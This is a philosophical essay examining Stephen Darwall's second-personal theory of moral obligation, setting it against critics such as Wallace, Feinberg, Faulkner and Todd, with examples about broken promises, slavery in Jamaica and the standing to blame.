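A claim to compensation does not always show that someone did wrong. A driver who swerves through Stephanie's hedge to avoid a child may owe her a new hedge, but she has no reason to resent him. Darwall mentions such cases in a note and cites the legal philosopher Jules Coleman, who says the driver has "infringed" a right but not "violated" it.

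Darwall and Darwall also ask what a victim is doing when she sues, building on the work of John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky, two American legal scholars who see tort law as a way for victims to act against the people who wronged them. Goldberg and Zipursky sometimes describe this as retaliation, and Zipursky has suggested that punitive damages let a plaintiff be vindictive. Darwall and Darwall disagree, arguing that revenge belongs to honour cultures, in which an insult lowers the victim's status and she regains it by humiliating the person who insulted her. Someone who holds a wrongdoer accountable demands respect from him but still treats him as an equal who can answer for himself.

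In court, the arsonist can reply, and Stephanie has to argue from rules that would apply to anyone. She can therefore decide whether to bring a complaint, but not what makes one valid.

A person is not accountable to someone merely because she alone can sue him. Arthur Ripstein, a legal philosopher who follows Kant, argues that only the victim can claim back what the wrongdoer took because it is still hers. On the Kantian view, a right is an entitlement to use force to protect what one has. Darwall and Darwall reply that, on this account, a man who burned down Stephanie's house would have no grounds to object if she recovered its value, but he would not have to answer to her for burning it down. To hold him accountable, she needs the authority to make demands of him as well as permission to take something from him.

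### An outsider's indignation

R. Jay Wallace, an American philosopher who shares much of Darwall's view of blame, argued in 2007 that Darwall should have explained second-personal reasons in terms of directed duties, rather than the reverse. Wallace suggested that such reasons belong only where one person owes something to another.

Wallace's example was his own indignation at Robert Mugabe, then president of Zimbabwe, who was having political opponents beaten and intimidated. Wallace accepted that he was holding Mugabe to a demand for humane treatment, and that Mugabe had good reason to comply. But Wallace denied that this reason came from his own authority. If anyone's authority was involved, he wrote, it was "surely the authority of Mugabe's political opponents".

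Darwall concedes much of this. When a sergeant orders her troops to fall in, she gives them a reason they didn't have before. An indignant philosopher in California gives Mugabe no new reason, since Mugabe was obligated to stop the beatings whether or not anyone in California knew of them. Darwall also agrees that only the dissidents have individual authority here. But he insists that the outsider must be assuming some authority, and asks what the outsider's blame could amount to otherwise.

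The outsider might merely be informing Mugabe of a moral standard, or of the demands that the dissidents are entitled to make. But Mugabe might already know all this, and the outsider would still be indignant on hearing that he did. Wallace himself holds that people who feel indignation hold someone to a demand, which is more than drawing his attention to one. Alternatively, the outsider might be issuing a bare order, without claiming that it is legitimate. Darwall thinks that only a cynic about morality, such as Nietzsche, could accept this. He concludes that the outsider presents his demand as legitimate and so assumes a right to make it. Since the outsider doesn't have this right as a private individual, he must be adding his voice to a demand that the moral community already makes of everyone, which Darwall compares to seconding a motion.

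Coleen Macnamara's survey of the field describes two other views of blame. George Sher thinks that blame comes from believing that someone has behaved badly and wishing that he had not. T. M. Scanlon thinks that to blame someone is to change how one relates to him because he has damaged the relationship. Neither view makes blame a piece of information or an order, and neither obviously requires authority. But they do not help Wallace much, because he agrees with Darwall that blame involves a demand.

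Wallace gives a better answer in his 2019 book *The Moral Nexus*, where he argues that every moral obligation consists in a claim that someone has against the person under the obligation. According to *Moral Obligation* (2022), an article in *Ergo*, Ariel Zylberman reached the same view independently. As Lewis explains Wallace's view, an outsider can blame a wrongdoer only by taking up, in some sense, the victim's standpoint, so the outsider's blame is a vicarious form of the victim's resentment. On this view, the man who is indignant at Mugabe is making the dissidents' demand, and his demand is legitimate because theirs is.

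But suppose the dissidents forgave Mugabe to get a peace settlement, and asked everyone else to let the matter rest. An outsider who stayed indignant might be a nuisance, but Mugabe would still deserve the indignation. If the outsider had only borrowed the dissidents' authority, it is hard to see how he could keep it after they forgave Mugabe. Wallace could reply that the outsider shares the resentment that the dissidents would be *warranted* in feeling, and that they can forgive Mugabe without making that resentment unwarranted. That seems right, but it means that the outsider may be indignant whatever the dissidents decide, so he has some entitlement of his own.

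Darwall is therefore right that the outsider's standing does not derive from the victims' standing. It is less clear that it amounts to authority. It could be just a privilege in Hohfeld's sense, so that the outsider does nothing wrong by being indignant but Mugabe owes him no reply. Darwall thinks Mugabe is answerable to everyone, but he doesn't claim that everyone may blame Mugabe to his face, so his view is closer to the privilege view than it first appears. Wallace is right about the remaining powers, because no outsider can accept Mugabe's apology or forgive him for the beatings.

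Darwall also argues that even the dissidents' authority depends on everyone's. He imagines them complaining to Mugabe and asks what Mugabe would have to do to accept their complaint properly. Mugabe could hear them out, or put up with their anger without protest, and still think the complaint baseless. To accept it, he would have to see that he deserved their resentment, and Darwall says that this means feeling guilty. A guilty person sees himself through his victims' eyes, but he also blames himself, as anyone else could blame him. So, Darwall argues, Mugabe can recognise the dissidents' individual authority only by using the representative authority that he shares with them, and individual authority cannot exist without representative authority.

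### Two promises and one morning

Wallace argues that every moral obligation is an obligation to somebody. Darwall grants this for the sake of argument, but still thinks that morality cannot be directed "all the way down", because we also need the idea of an act that is simply wrong.

Darwall's example is a man who has made two promises and cannot keep both. Suppose he promised to help Stephanie and also to drive his brother to the hospital at the same hour. He knows what he owes and to whom, but the two obligations conflict, so he has to ask which is weightier. He owes the help to Stephanie and the lift to his brother, but he does not owe the weight of either obligation to anyone. If he concludes that he must drive his brother, he is deciding what he is obliged to do all things considered. Darwall argues that this kind of obligation is not directed, meaning that it is not owed to anyone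 in particular.

If the promiser decides that the two promises cannot be compared, or that he will do wrong whichever he keeps, he is still making a judgement about doing wrong, and not only about whom he wrongs.

The promiser might try to set obligation aside and ask only what he has most moral reason to do. Darwall answers with a case adapted from the philosopher Frances Kamm. On his way, the promiser comes across an accident victim with crushed kidneys, who will die unless the promiser gives up one of his own. Giving the kidney would be morally better than keeping either promise, but nobody could reasonably demand it of him. So he is not always obliged to do what he has most moral reason to do. He would not wrong Stephanie if he failed to turn up because he gave the kidney, or wrong the accident victim by keeping his kidney. But he would wrong a child drowning in a shallow pool if he walked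 past to save his shoes. Darwall sees no way to explain the difference unless we already know that leaving the child is wrong and keeping the kidney is not.

Wallace seems to have a way to work out who has a claim without first deciding what is simply wrong. On Lewis's account of his view, someone's interest in being rescued gives her a claim on a person who is well placed to help at little sacrifice to himself. The child therefore has a claim on the man with the shoes. The accident victim does not, because meeting that need would take a far greater sacrifice.

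The example of the two promises is harder to answer, because both claims are good and somebody has to be disappointed. A defender of Wallace could say that Stephanie has no fair complaint once the brother's claim proves stronger. But to find out which claim is stronger, the promiser has to compare them from a position that is neither Stephanie's nor his brother's. The example alone does not show that a moral community has authority over the promiser. For that, Darwall also needs his view that wrongness is a matter of what people may be blamed for, and that those who blame assume an authority that everyone shares.

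### Whether the victim's authority is borrowed

Other critics think that Darwall gives the victim too little authority. *Bipolar Obligations, Recognition Respect, and Second-Personal Morality* (*The Journal of Ethics*, 2019; title as listed on PhilPeople) starts from the idea that we should respect other people as the *source* of what we owe them. In its example, Jane is in hospital and her friend owes her a visit. On Darwall's view Jane can demand the visit, but so can Peter and Stan, as members of the moral community, and Jane could not have her authority unless they had theirs. The objection is that the community's demand then settles whether the friend must go, and Jane can only join in that demand. If he went because the community demanded it, he would do the right thing but fail to respect Jane as the source of his obligation.

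The paper considers a reply on Darwall's behalf. Green is a distinct colour even though everything green is coloured. Similarly, everyone who wrongs another person also does wrong, but this does not turn the victim's authority into the community's. The paper answers that Darwall claims more than this, since he thinks the victim's authority *depends* on the community's. That is a fair reading of him, but one thing can depend on another without coming from it. A debt in pounds depends on a currency that other people accept, yet the borrower owes the money because the lender lent it to him. Darwall says repeatedly that the victim has her authority as the particular individual to whom the wrongdoer had an obligation. Lewis therefore goes too far when he writes that, for Darwall, I owe it to you to keep off your foot because you represent the moral community.

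Darwall could also point to the powers that only Jane has. She can tell her friend he needn't come, and if he lets her down she can demand an apology or forgive him. The paper's reply is that these powers apply only once the community has settled that he has a duty. This is hard to believe about promises, because a promiser comes to owe his help through an exchange with the promisee, who could have turned down his offer. The reply is more convincing about duties to strangers. The man on the train had to keep off the woman's foot before either of them had spoken, and it is hard to say what her authority adds to that duty if everyone else can demand the same of him.

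The paper would base the friend's duty on reasons that he and Jane share, from a standpoint that leaves out Peter and Stan. But then Stan is injured in a car accident and needs the friend's help too. The paper says that both claims are valid and that the friend faces a dilemma. He still has to decide where to go, so he is in the same position as the man with two promises.

### Acting for the right holder

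Everyone in this dispute thinks individual authority belongs to the person with the claim. But in the paper about the two promises, Darwall says that only the right holder has it, then adds "or perhaps those who are authorized to act on her behalf". He does not develop the remark.

Ordinary life gives it some support. Stephanie could ask her sister to ring the promiser and tell him not to come, and he would then be free to stay in the café. If the sister were only passing on Stephanie's decision, she would exercise no authority of her own. But Stephanie might instead say that she couldn't face thinking about the move and ask her sister to deal with him. The sister would then make the decision herself, although the discretion was supposed to be Stephanie's. If she let him off and Stephanie was furious when she found out, it is not obvious whether he would still have to go.

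Some powers are probably easier to hand over than others. Lawyers collect compensation for their clients, and Stephanie's sister could surely take the money for the removal men. It is harder to see how she could forgive the promiser on Stephanie's behalf, if forgiving him means getting past a resentment that Stephanie still feels. Darwall does not distinguish these powers in his remark. He also does not say who can do the authorising, or whether anyone could act for Stephanie if she were dead or too ill to be asked. Nor does he say whether a representative must be able to answer to Stephanie for what they do, as her sister would have to if she released the promiser without asking.

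## Why claimants matter if duties bind before anyone claims them

A man who held slaves in Jamaica in 1780 wronged them even if nobody told him to stop. Suppose the people on his estate were too frightened to object, his neighbours held slaves too, and no preacher or magistrate he had met saw anything wrong with it. He still had a duty to free the people he held. But if a moral demand binds because someone has the standing to make it, it is hard to see what bound him when nobody made any demand.

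Philosophers call this the problem of antecedence, because the duty seems to be there before the demand. Janis David Schaab sets it out in *Moral Obligation* to defend Darwall against it. The critics R. Jay Wallace and Ariel Zylberman read Darwall as saying that people have an obligation only if, and because, someone demands something of them. That is plausible for a sergeant's order to her troops but not for slavery. Anyone who told the Jamaican owner to free his slaves would have been entitled to do so because he was already doing wrong, so the demand could not have made his conduct wrong.

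The worry predates Darwall's book. In 1958 the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that talk of moral obligation treats morality as a body of law, and that it makes little sense once people stop believing in a divine lawgiver. As Stern recounts in *Darwall on Second-Personal Ethics* (2014), she rejected society as a replacement for God because societies have enforced some terrible rules, such as those for persecuting Jews, and have failed to enforce some essential ones, such as a rule against slavery. Darwall answers Anscombe by putting all of us in the lawgiver's place. If that meant morality consists of whatever people actually demand, slavery would have been permissible wherever people tolerated it.

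### Authority without a demand

For Darwall, a duty depends on someone having the authority to demand something, even if they never do. The man on the woman's foot had to move even while she slept, because she had the authority to demand it, and the people on the Jamaican estate had the same kind of authority while they kept quiet. Stern points out that, by the same test, Germans had no obligation to persecute Jews even though their government called for it, because nobody could legitimately demand it.

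Darwall uses a contractualist test to decide which demands are legitimate. Contractualism treats morality as a set of rules that people could justify to one another. On this view, an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject as a standard for people to hold one another to. He thinks anyone who makes a demand is already committed to this view. A demand that passes the test is "in force" even if no one ever utters it, while one that fails "misfires" and gives nobody a reason to comply. The demand to free one's slaves passes easily, since the slaves could reasonably reject any principle that let others own them.

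But now the principle alone seems to determine what the owner must do. If so, someone who demands that he free his slaves is only reporting what the principle requires. She would again be an adviser, with only epistemic authority.

Schaab responds by treating demands as moves in a practice. The rules of chess make castling possible; before they existed, sliding a king and a rook along a board would just have been moving two pieces of wood. Schaab argues that the conditions on a valid demand are likewise part of what it is to demand anything, so they are not a separate moral standard that the person making the demand merely reports. The rules of a practice also create positions. Schaab suggests that "person" is such a position, as "player" is in chess, and that people count as making some demands just by occupying it. On this reading, everyone on the estate, including the owner, was demanding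 the slaves' freedom all along.

This answer is ingenious, but it uses "demand" for something that nobody involved need have said, thought or felt. Schaab (2023), in *Second-Personal Approaches to Moral Obligation*, concedes that whether the answer satisfies us depends partly on whether we care more about explaining obligation or keeping the ordinary meanings of "demand" and "person".

Schaab also accepts an unwelcome consequence, that there would be no obligations if nobody had ever made any demands. This does not release the Jamaican owner from obligation, since he presumably made demands often. But if one man captured another and worked him to death before people had learned to hold one another to account, Schaab's version of the theory implies that the captor violated no obligation. That is acceptable if the captor lacked second-personal competence, since we do not hold small children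 responsible either. It is much harder to accept if he could have understood a complaint but had never heard one.

Stern doubts that a merely ideal demand could create an actual obligation, any more than a contract binds someone who would have signed it but didn't. Darwall has a decent reply, which is that the authority to make the demand is actual even when the demand is not. The enslaved people were entitled to insist on their freedom. But this reply relies on their entitlement, which Wallace and Zylberman think is secondary.

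### Claims without authority

Wallace and Zylberman reverse Darwall's order of explanation. On their relational account of obligation, each person on the estate had a claim against the owner that he not hold her, and his duty corresponded to that claim. Because she had the claim, she was entitled to demand her freedom and to resent him for withholding it. Claims exist on this account whether or not anyone can press them, so the problem of antecedence does not arise.

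Zylberman wants the victim to be more than a marker of where the owner's duty lies. He has her say, "I am not the occasion of your moral fall. I am your victim." The account also seems to explain why obligations feel different from other reasons. Because the promiser owes Stephanie his help, he treats Saturday morning as taken and plans the rest of the weekend around it. He cannot make up for staying in the café by persuading two other people to keep their promises. If he does stay, she has a special interest in the matter and can fittingly complain.

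Schaab objects that these are all examples of obligations, so they already have the features that the account was supposed to explain. Wallace and Zylberman need to say what it is for a duty to be owed to someone without relying on the fact that it is a duty. Feinberg could say that to have a claim is to be in a position to claim something. Wallace and Zylberman can't, because they hold that the claim comes before any entitlement to make it. According to Schaab, this leaves them with claims as properties that people have in relation to one another, much as one person can be cleverer than another. An owner could note such a fact as he might note the weather. Schaab quotes the philosopher Frances Kamm, who imagined that a person with this outlook could truthfully tell his potential victim, "it's nothing personal, there's nothing between us, but you're really something."

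Wallace tries to connect claims with people's interests, but he rightly warns against reducing one to the other. A stranger in the park may have an interest in my smiling at him without having a claim to it. So something has to turn certain interests into claims. One of Wallace's suggestions is to ask which principles a person could reasonably reject, given what she stands to lose. Schaab replies that this yields claims only if we already treat her losses as grounds for complaint.

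The criticism is fair, but a defender of Darwall should not press it very hard, because Darwall's own concepts are defined in terms of one another. Wallace's explanation stops at claims, and Darwall's stops at authority. In the case of slavery, stopping at claims seems more natural. Most of us would say that the enslaved people were entitled to demand their freedom because the owner was wronging them, not that he was wronging them because they were entitled to demand it.

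Stern's example supports the same conclusion. Suppose the man standing on the woman's foot won't move, she is in agony, and a passer-by could easily pull him off. The passer-by ought to help. He may do so because he sees that walking on would wrong her, without wondering whether she could demand his help. Stern sees no reason to deny that he has responded to an obligation. Darwall can answer that she would be entitled to resent the passer-by if he walked on. That is true, but it shows only that her entitlement accompanies his obligation.

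Darwall thinks that only another person's authority could take away our freedom to do otherwise. Stern instead borrows Raz's idea of a pre-emptive reason and suggests that the woman's suffering might itself be one. The passer-by then shouldn't weigh it against his wish to get home, even if no one had authority over him. Stern admits that how suffering could do this is rather mysterious, but he thinks an ideal community of people making demands is no less mysterious.

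The relational account also explains duties to animals better. A sick dog cannot demand a trip to the vet, so on Darwall's view the moral community demands it for her, as Dr Seuss's Lorax speaks for the trees. Stern objects that the owner would then, strictly, have no obligation *to the dog*. Wallace can say that the dog has a claim even though she will never make one.

### Faulkner's poisoned well

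A third critic thinks that obligation ultimately depends on what people need. Faulkner (2014), in *The Moral Obligations of Trust*, draws on the Danish theologian Knud Ejler Løgstrup, who wrote that a person who trusts us has placed some part of his life in our hands. In one of Faulkner's examples, a man's partner is having an affair, his friend knows, and it would clearly be best for the man to know too. If he asks, the friend should tell him. But if he never asks and later finds out that the friend knew, he would resent the friend's silence. Faulkner concludes that the friend's reason to speak was the man's need to know, and that asking would only have made the need obvious.

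His other main example is a traveller in a parched country who stops at a homestead and asks for water from the well. The householder tells him he can't have that water, goes in and shuts the door. Some animals have drowned in the well and poisoned it, and the householder has gone to fetch clean water from a tank at the back. The traveller doesn't know this and resents the refusal. His resentment carries a demand for water from the well, but he has no authority to demand it, because giving it to him would be wrong.

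Darwall could say that the moral community is what holds the householder responsible, so that a mistake by one thirsty man makes no difference. Faulkner replies with a dilemma:

- If this means an actual community, it may be just as mistaken as the traveller. Wallace had made a similar point about downtrodden people, whose neighbours may be no more bothered by their treatment than they are themselves.
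- If it means an ideal community, then finding out what it would demand is no easier than finding out what God would demand. And the authority now belongs to this imaginary body, so the householder no longer seems to be accountable to the *traveller*.

Faulkner concludes that obligation is not second-personal "all the way down".

The argument proves less than that. Darwall never held that every demand is valid, and he can say that the state of the well helps to determine which ones are. It is hard to find out what an ideal community would demand, but anyone who thinks a whole society can be wrong about morality faces that difficulty. On accountability, Faulkner seems to conflate the source of a standard with the person who may invoke it. If Parliament passes a law that lets tenants sue for repairs, a landlord who breaks it has to answer to his tenant, even though Parliament made the law.

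Faulkner's examples establish that the householder's duty arises from the traveller's thirst, not from his claim. Likewise, the enslaved people's situation was enough to make it wrong for the Jamaican owner to hold them.

So neither Darwall nor Wallace can say that the claims people make are important because duties would not exist without them. Darwall may never have wanted to say this, since he agrees that no one had to speak up to make slavery wrong. He can keep his account of what being under an obligation involves. The slave owner had to answer for what he was doing, and the people he held were entitled to make him answer. Wallace would agree, but they differ about whether that entitlement explains the duty or follows from it. I think the case of slavery gives Wallace a modest advantage.

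### A country without claims

In *The Nature and Value of Rights*, Feinberg (1970) imagined Nowheresville, a country where nobody can give permission, to find out what a decent society would lack if it had no rights. He built the country up in stages, first making its people kinder than we are.

Feinberg then added duties to Nowheresville, but only in the sense of things that people must do. The word "duty" once suggested something due to someone, but people now use it for whatever the law or their conscience requires. Motorists in Nowheresville have to stop at red lights. They owe this to the law and not to each other, so when two cars collide, neither driver has a grievance, no matter whose fault it was.

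People there can also deserve things, as a good joke deserves a laugh. A servant who works exceptionally well deserves a reward, and a good master will usually give him one. If the master forgets, the servant does not think to complain. Feinberg contrasts him with the New York cab driver, whose tip is officially a gift but who believes he is owed it and will tell a stingy passenger so.

Finally, Feinberg allowed promises, contracts and marriages, but the duties they create are all owed to God, or to a sovereign who holds every right in the country. A husband who breaks his vows there has wronged God and owes his wife no apology. Feinberg thought that small children go through a similar stage. A boy who has kicked his brother will gladly apologise to his father, whose good opinion he wants back, but he balks at apologising to his brother, because that would mean admitting that his brother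 is someone he can wrong.

The inhabitants of Nowheresville never claim anything. They may resort to force or trickery when someone treats them badly, but they do not insist on what is theirs. Suppose the Jamaican owner lived there and came to believe that the sovereign forbade slavery. He might free everyone on his estate the same day. They would be glad and perhaps grateful, but it would not occur to them that he had anything to answer for.

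Something has gone badly wrong in Nowheresville, but Feinberg took away both rights and the activity of claiming them. The people on the real estate in Jamaica were in a different predicament, because they had rights but could not press them. Feinberg himself says that a person may have a claim without knowing about it, or without making it, for instance because she expects the courts to be corrupt. So Nowheresville gives us a good idea of what it would be like to have no rights, but less of an idea of what a person who has a right adds by claiming it.

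### Claiming that, and making claim to

In the earlier example, Smith owes Jones five dollars. A bystander who claims *that* the money belongs to Jones is asserting it insistently because she wants people to take notice. Such a claim need not be about rights, since someone can also claim that the earth is flat.

Stephanie makes claim *to* her umbrella when she hands in her cloakroom ticket to get it back. Feinberg calls this performative claiming because it has legal consequences of its own. He says that only the holder of a right, "or someone speaking in his name", can make claim to something in this way. He does not explain here how a person comes to speak in someone else's name.

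Jonker objects that this contrast assumes an existing debt, but that is not a problem here, because we are already assuming that the duty exists and asking what the claim adds.

One sentence can both claim that someone has a right and make claim to it. If a man on the estate tells the owner "You have no right to keep me here", he is claiming that he has a right to leave. An abolitionist in London can claim the same thing, and may have better arguments for it. But the man is also making claim to his own freedom, which the abolitionist could do only on his behalf.

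Feinberg describes a third notion, *having* a claim. Someone has a claim when her case is good enough to deserve a hearing, even if it fails in the end. Lawyers speak of a prima facie case, one that will succeed unless the other side can answer it. She may not have a right to what she asks for, but she does have a right to a fair hearing.

### What Stephanie adds by complaining

Suppose the promiser never leaves the café, and that evening he gets a note from Stephanie's neighbour, who saw everything. The note happens to match word for word what Stephanie would have written, but the neighbour signed it in his own name and she knows nothing about it. The same note from Stephanie might have added as many as four things: a use of her powers, information, recognition of her as an equal, and an answer owed to her in particular.

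A lecturer's class notes from Pomona College present a narrower view, that claiming can make a difference only if it is a power, meaning that it changes other people's rights and duties. Some claims clearly are powers. When a loan is repayable on demand, the borrower need not pay until the lender asks. Stephanie's powers as the promisee are of this kind, and the neighbour cannot exercise them with a note.

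Stephanie can also change what the promiser ought to do without using a power. If she tells him beforehand that the van is coming at eight, not nine, he ought to get up earlier, but she has only given him a fact, and the van driver could have done that just as well. If she says that she would rather move on Sunday, he is free on Saturday because she has decided it, so it matters that she was the speaker. Faulkner borrows terms for this contrast from the philosopher David Enoch, who calls a reason "triggering" when it arises because someone has changed the facts so that an existing reason applies, and "robust" when it does not arise in this way.

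The central wrong of slavery had little to do with powers. The duty not to enslave holds whether or not anyone asks, and the victim cannot waive it. If claiming were only the exercise of powers, an enslaved man who demanded his freedom would have added nothing, because his owner's duties were the same before and after he spoke. That is hard to believe, which counts against the lecturer's view.

Information is the most obvious thing he could have added. Stephanie, too, may be the only person who knows that she hurt her back lifting the wardrobe alone. But once the neighbour has found this out, his note is as good a source as hers. Victims often know best what happened to them because they were there. This gives them epistemic authority, but others can acquire it, and victims can also be wrong, as the traveller at the well was. The value of information therefore depends on what is said and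 how reliable the source is, not on whether the speaker has standing.

Who the victim is may still affect how much other people notice. In *Moral Patiency Partially Grounds Moral Agency*, Behdadi distinguishes between seeing someone whose interests matter as an object of concern and seeing her as someone who might make claims on us. Behdadi argues that people who see her only in the first way tend to miss morally relevant facts, even when they mean well. This psychological claim needs evidence, but it is believable. A kind master who thinks of his servants as people to look after may never wonder what they would say to him if they could. However, Behdadi also thinks that the prospect of someone addressing us, real or imagined, is enough to make us see her in the second way. If so, a sufficiently vivid letter from the neighbour might have the same effect as one from Stephanie.

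Feinberg cared most about recognition. He thought that having rights lets people look others in the eye and feel equal to anyone, and that human dignity may just be the recognisable capacity to assert claims. Respecting a person would then mean thinking of her as someone who can make claims.

It is doubtful that self-respect requires being able to make claims. In Pomona College's *Claims and self-respect*, another set of class notes on Feinberg, the lecturer asks why being able to *criticise* other people wouldn't be enough. If the inhabitants of Nowheresville could criticise each other but not make claims, they could still tell a drunk driver that he had behaved disgracefully, and they could respect themselves as much as we respect ourselves. But the driver's victim could say no more to him than any bystander could, and that seems to me a real loss, whatever it did to her self-respect.

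If infants have dignity, it can't depend on the capacity to claim. *Feinberg's Two Concepts of Rights* (2005) argues that Feinberg's theory of what rights are is in fundamental tension with his account of who can have them.

Recognition depends partly on who speaks. Anyone can correctly say that Stephanie is the promiser's equal, and the neighbour's note may persuade him of it, but nobody else can be treated as an equal in her place. If he takes the neighbour's complaint seriously and then dismisses an identical one from Stephanie, he insults her even though he has accepted the argument. But she does not have to complain to be his equal. On Feinberg's account it is enough that she could, and she loses no dignity by keeping quiet out of fear.

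Even if a duty binds before anyone claims it, the claimant matters because the wrongdoer owes her an answer. Darwall says that resentment comes with an implicit RSVP, because it invites the wrongdoer to account for himself. If Stephanie writes to the promiser and he throws the letter away, he has done her a second wrong. If he throws away the neighbour's note, he may be rude, and he may be ignoring a good point, but he could reasonably say that he will discuss it with Stephanie, because she is the one he owes an explanation.

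He owed her an explanation even before she wrote, and decent people apologise without waiting for a letter. Her complaint adds most when there is some doubt about whether he did wrong. In the poisoned well case, the traveller was mistaken in thinking he should have water from the well, so his demand created no duty to give him any. But he had asked the householder for something he badly needed, and the householder, in refusing, should have told him that the well was poisoned. In Feinberg's terms, the traveller had a claim that entitled him to a hearing even though he had no right to what he was asking for. Faulkner uses the case to show that demands do not create duties. The case also shows that a claimant can be owed an answer even when he is wrong, which would make no sense if claims mattered only as evidence of what people ought to do.

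### What freed people claimed for themselves

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson has written about how Britain and other societies came to reject slavery. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), she asks how we can tell moral progress from mere change without assuming that our own views are right. She suggests looking at how the change came about. We have some reason to trust a new norm if people reached it through a process that reduced their biases, or through what she calls experiments in living, where they try out a norm and learn from the results.

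She opens a lecture on the subject with John Newton, an English slave trader. According to University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, Newton was deeply religious and had no scruples about the trade while he was in it. He looked back on it with horror only later, when the abolitionist movement had begun to challenge it seriously. Newton had a duty to stop all along, and he can hardly have lacked evidence that his captives objected. A plausible explanation is that he did not hear their objections as complaints he had to answer. If so, it took a movement in Britain to make him hear them that way, because the captives' own protests had not been enough.

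Their allies flooded the country with pamphlets, sermons and petitions, and boycotted sugar that slaves had grown, according to HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023). It attributes the end of the British slave trade in 1807, and of slavery in 1833, to the persistence of these activists and to resistance by enslaved people across the Atlantic. Nobody can say with confidence how much each contributed.

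Enslaved people who refuse to work and say why are addressing a claim to their masters. Resistance does not always make a claim, since Feinberg's Nowheresvillians also use force, and a man who slips away at night may want only to escape. Pamphleteers could argue that slavery violated enslaved people's rights, but a reader who had thought of enslaved people only as objects of pity might find it harder to ignore them when they insisted on those rights themselves.

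Claimants contributed most clearly after emancipation. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, points out that every society that ended slavery, including Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, then had to experiment with free labour. Freed people disputed the terms, and she argues that these disputes were critical in shaping how people understood freedom. The abolitionists' arguments that no human being should own another had left open whether a man was free if he had to work the same hours in the same field for a wage he had no say in.

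Some of what freed people contributed here was information, since they knew from experience which arrangements were too much like slavery. Anderson holds that systematic biases are more likely to be corrected when everyone affected can help set up such experiments and interpret them. A planter might call free labour a failure because his estate was producing less sugar, while the people who had left it to grow their own food thought free labour was going well. In principle, a careful outsider could have collected and reported their opinions.

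No outsider could have refused the work for the freed men, though. Once a freed man's labour was his own, it was up to him whether to accept a planter's terms. A sympathetic observer who wrote that he would refuse was making a prediction. When the man himself refused, the planter had no right to his labour and had to make a better offer or do without him.

Anderson's evidence is strongest on the point about bias. It comes from a few large upheavals with many causes, so it does not show that abolition would have failed without the claims of enslaved people. But Britain's settlement suggests what can happen when a country accepts an argument without answering to the people it concerns. When Parliament abolished slavery, it compensated the owners but not the people they had enslaved.

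## When a critic is right but lacks standing

Suppose Stephanie rings the promiser on Saturday evening to reproach him for not coming, and he reminds her that last spring she promised to help *him* move and went to the beach instead. He has no excuse and admits that he should have come, but he says she is in no position to complain.

G. A. Cohen (2006), in *Casting the First Stone*, was one of the first philosophers to write about replies like this. According to the long extracts in Todd's *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame* (2019), Cohen distinguished three ways to answer a critic. A person can deny having done the thing, admit it but claim a justification or an excuse, or, without addressing the charge, dispute her critic's standing to condemn her in good faith.

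Cohen began with Zvi Shtauber, the Israeli ambassador to Britain, who had said on BBC radio in 2003 that no grievance could justify deliberately targeting innocent civilians. Cohen thought Israel's condemnation of Palestinian terrorism was out of place. A later paper, also called *Casting the first stone*, makes the same kind of objection to Cohen's article. It argues that his own condemnation was ungrounded and motivated by anger, and that he therefore had no standing to voice it.

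### Hypocrisy, complicity and meddling

The promiser is accusing Stephanie of hypocrisy. Fritz and Miller, in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*, give the example of Jeff and Kate, who both cheat on the law school entrance exam. When Jeff finds out that Kate cheated and reproaches her, she can ask who he is to blame her, even though she knows she did wrong.

A critic may also lack standing because they contributed to the wrong. Cohen's example is a Nazi officer who orders a soldier to do something terrible. The soldier should refuse, even if he would be killed for it, but the officer can't condemn him for obeying, though everyone else can. Similarly, if the friend in the café had begged the promiser to stay for another coffee, she would be badly placed to reproach him for staying.

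Other critics are meddling. Herstein (2017), in *Understanding Standing*, imagines the French government demanding that Britain abolish its monarchy. Even if Britain should abolish it, the British government could ignore the demand because the monarchy is none of France's business. It could not so easily ignore the same demand from the Scottish Parliament. In another example, a stranger in a park orders a boy to stop picking on a smaller child. The boy's parents may agree that somebody had to stop him and still be angry that the stranger did it. Herstein also describes cases where the critic lacks a certain status, as when members of an ethnic group will accept some criticisms only from one another.

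People who criticise without standing often apologise first, saying "I know it's none of my business, but…" or "I know I'm the last person who can ask this." Herstein takes these apologies as a sign that such critics wrong the person they criticise, even when the criticism is right.

### Feeling blame and voicing it

Todd thinks that a meddler lacks the standing to voice blame, while a hypocrite lacks the standing even to feel it. In his example, Ian keeps interrupting his partner, Ira. If his friends Julius and Keegan blamed him for it, Ian could fairly tell either of them to mind his own business. But Keegan interrupts his own partner in the same way, so Ian could also ask who Keegan is to blame him. If both friends keep quiet, Julius can still be indignant in private, and perhaps he ought to be, but Todd denies that Keegan is entitled to be.

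Darwall separates the attitude from the speech too, but he gives *anyone* the standing to hold the attitude towards a wrongdoer who has no excuse. Taken literally, that includes Keegan. Darwall could hardly exclude people for having done wrong, since wrongdoers who feel guilty rely on the same authority.

A referee for Todd's paper also defended Keegan, suggesting that his indignation at Ian is perfectly appropriate and that his only fault is feeling none towards himself. Todd answers with the example of a colleague who never replies to emails on time and never blames himself for it. This is annoying, but it is more annoying when he complains about one late reply of yours, so Todd concludes that the colleague's blame is objectionable as well as his lack of self-blame. But the colleague complains out loud, so the example doesn't show that he would have done anything wrong by fuming in silence.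 Todd needs that conclusion to argue that hypocrisy rules out even unexpressed blame.

### Hypocrisy and equality

R. Jay Wallace, whose 2010 article Todd quotes at length, argues that people who blame others commit themselves to examining their own conduct. A hypocrite breaks this commitment. She exposes someone else to disapproval while shielding herself from it, as if her interest in avoiding disapproval counted for more than the other person's. Wallace concludes that hypocritical blame violates the equal standing of persons.

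This explains why Kate might feel insulted, but it fits private blame less well, because Jeff exposes nobody to disapproval if he keeps his thoughts to himself. Todd adds that people can be hypocritical about fictional characters. A cruel viewer may rage at King Joffrey, a villain in *Game of Thrones*, but he can't owe Joffrey equal treatment. Todd also doubts that blaming someone brings a duty to examine yourself. If a friend forgets to collect you from the airport, you can be angry with him without first reviewing your own record.

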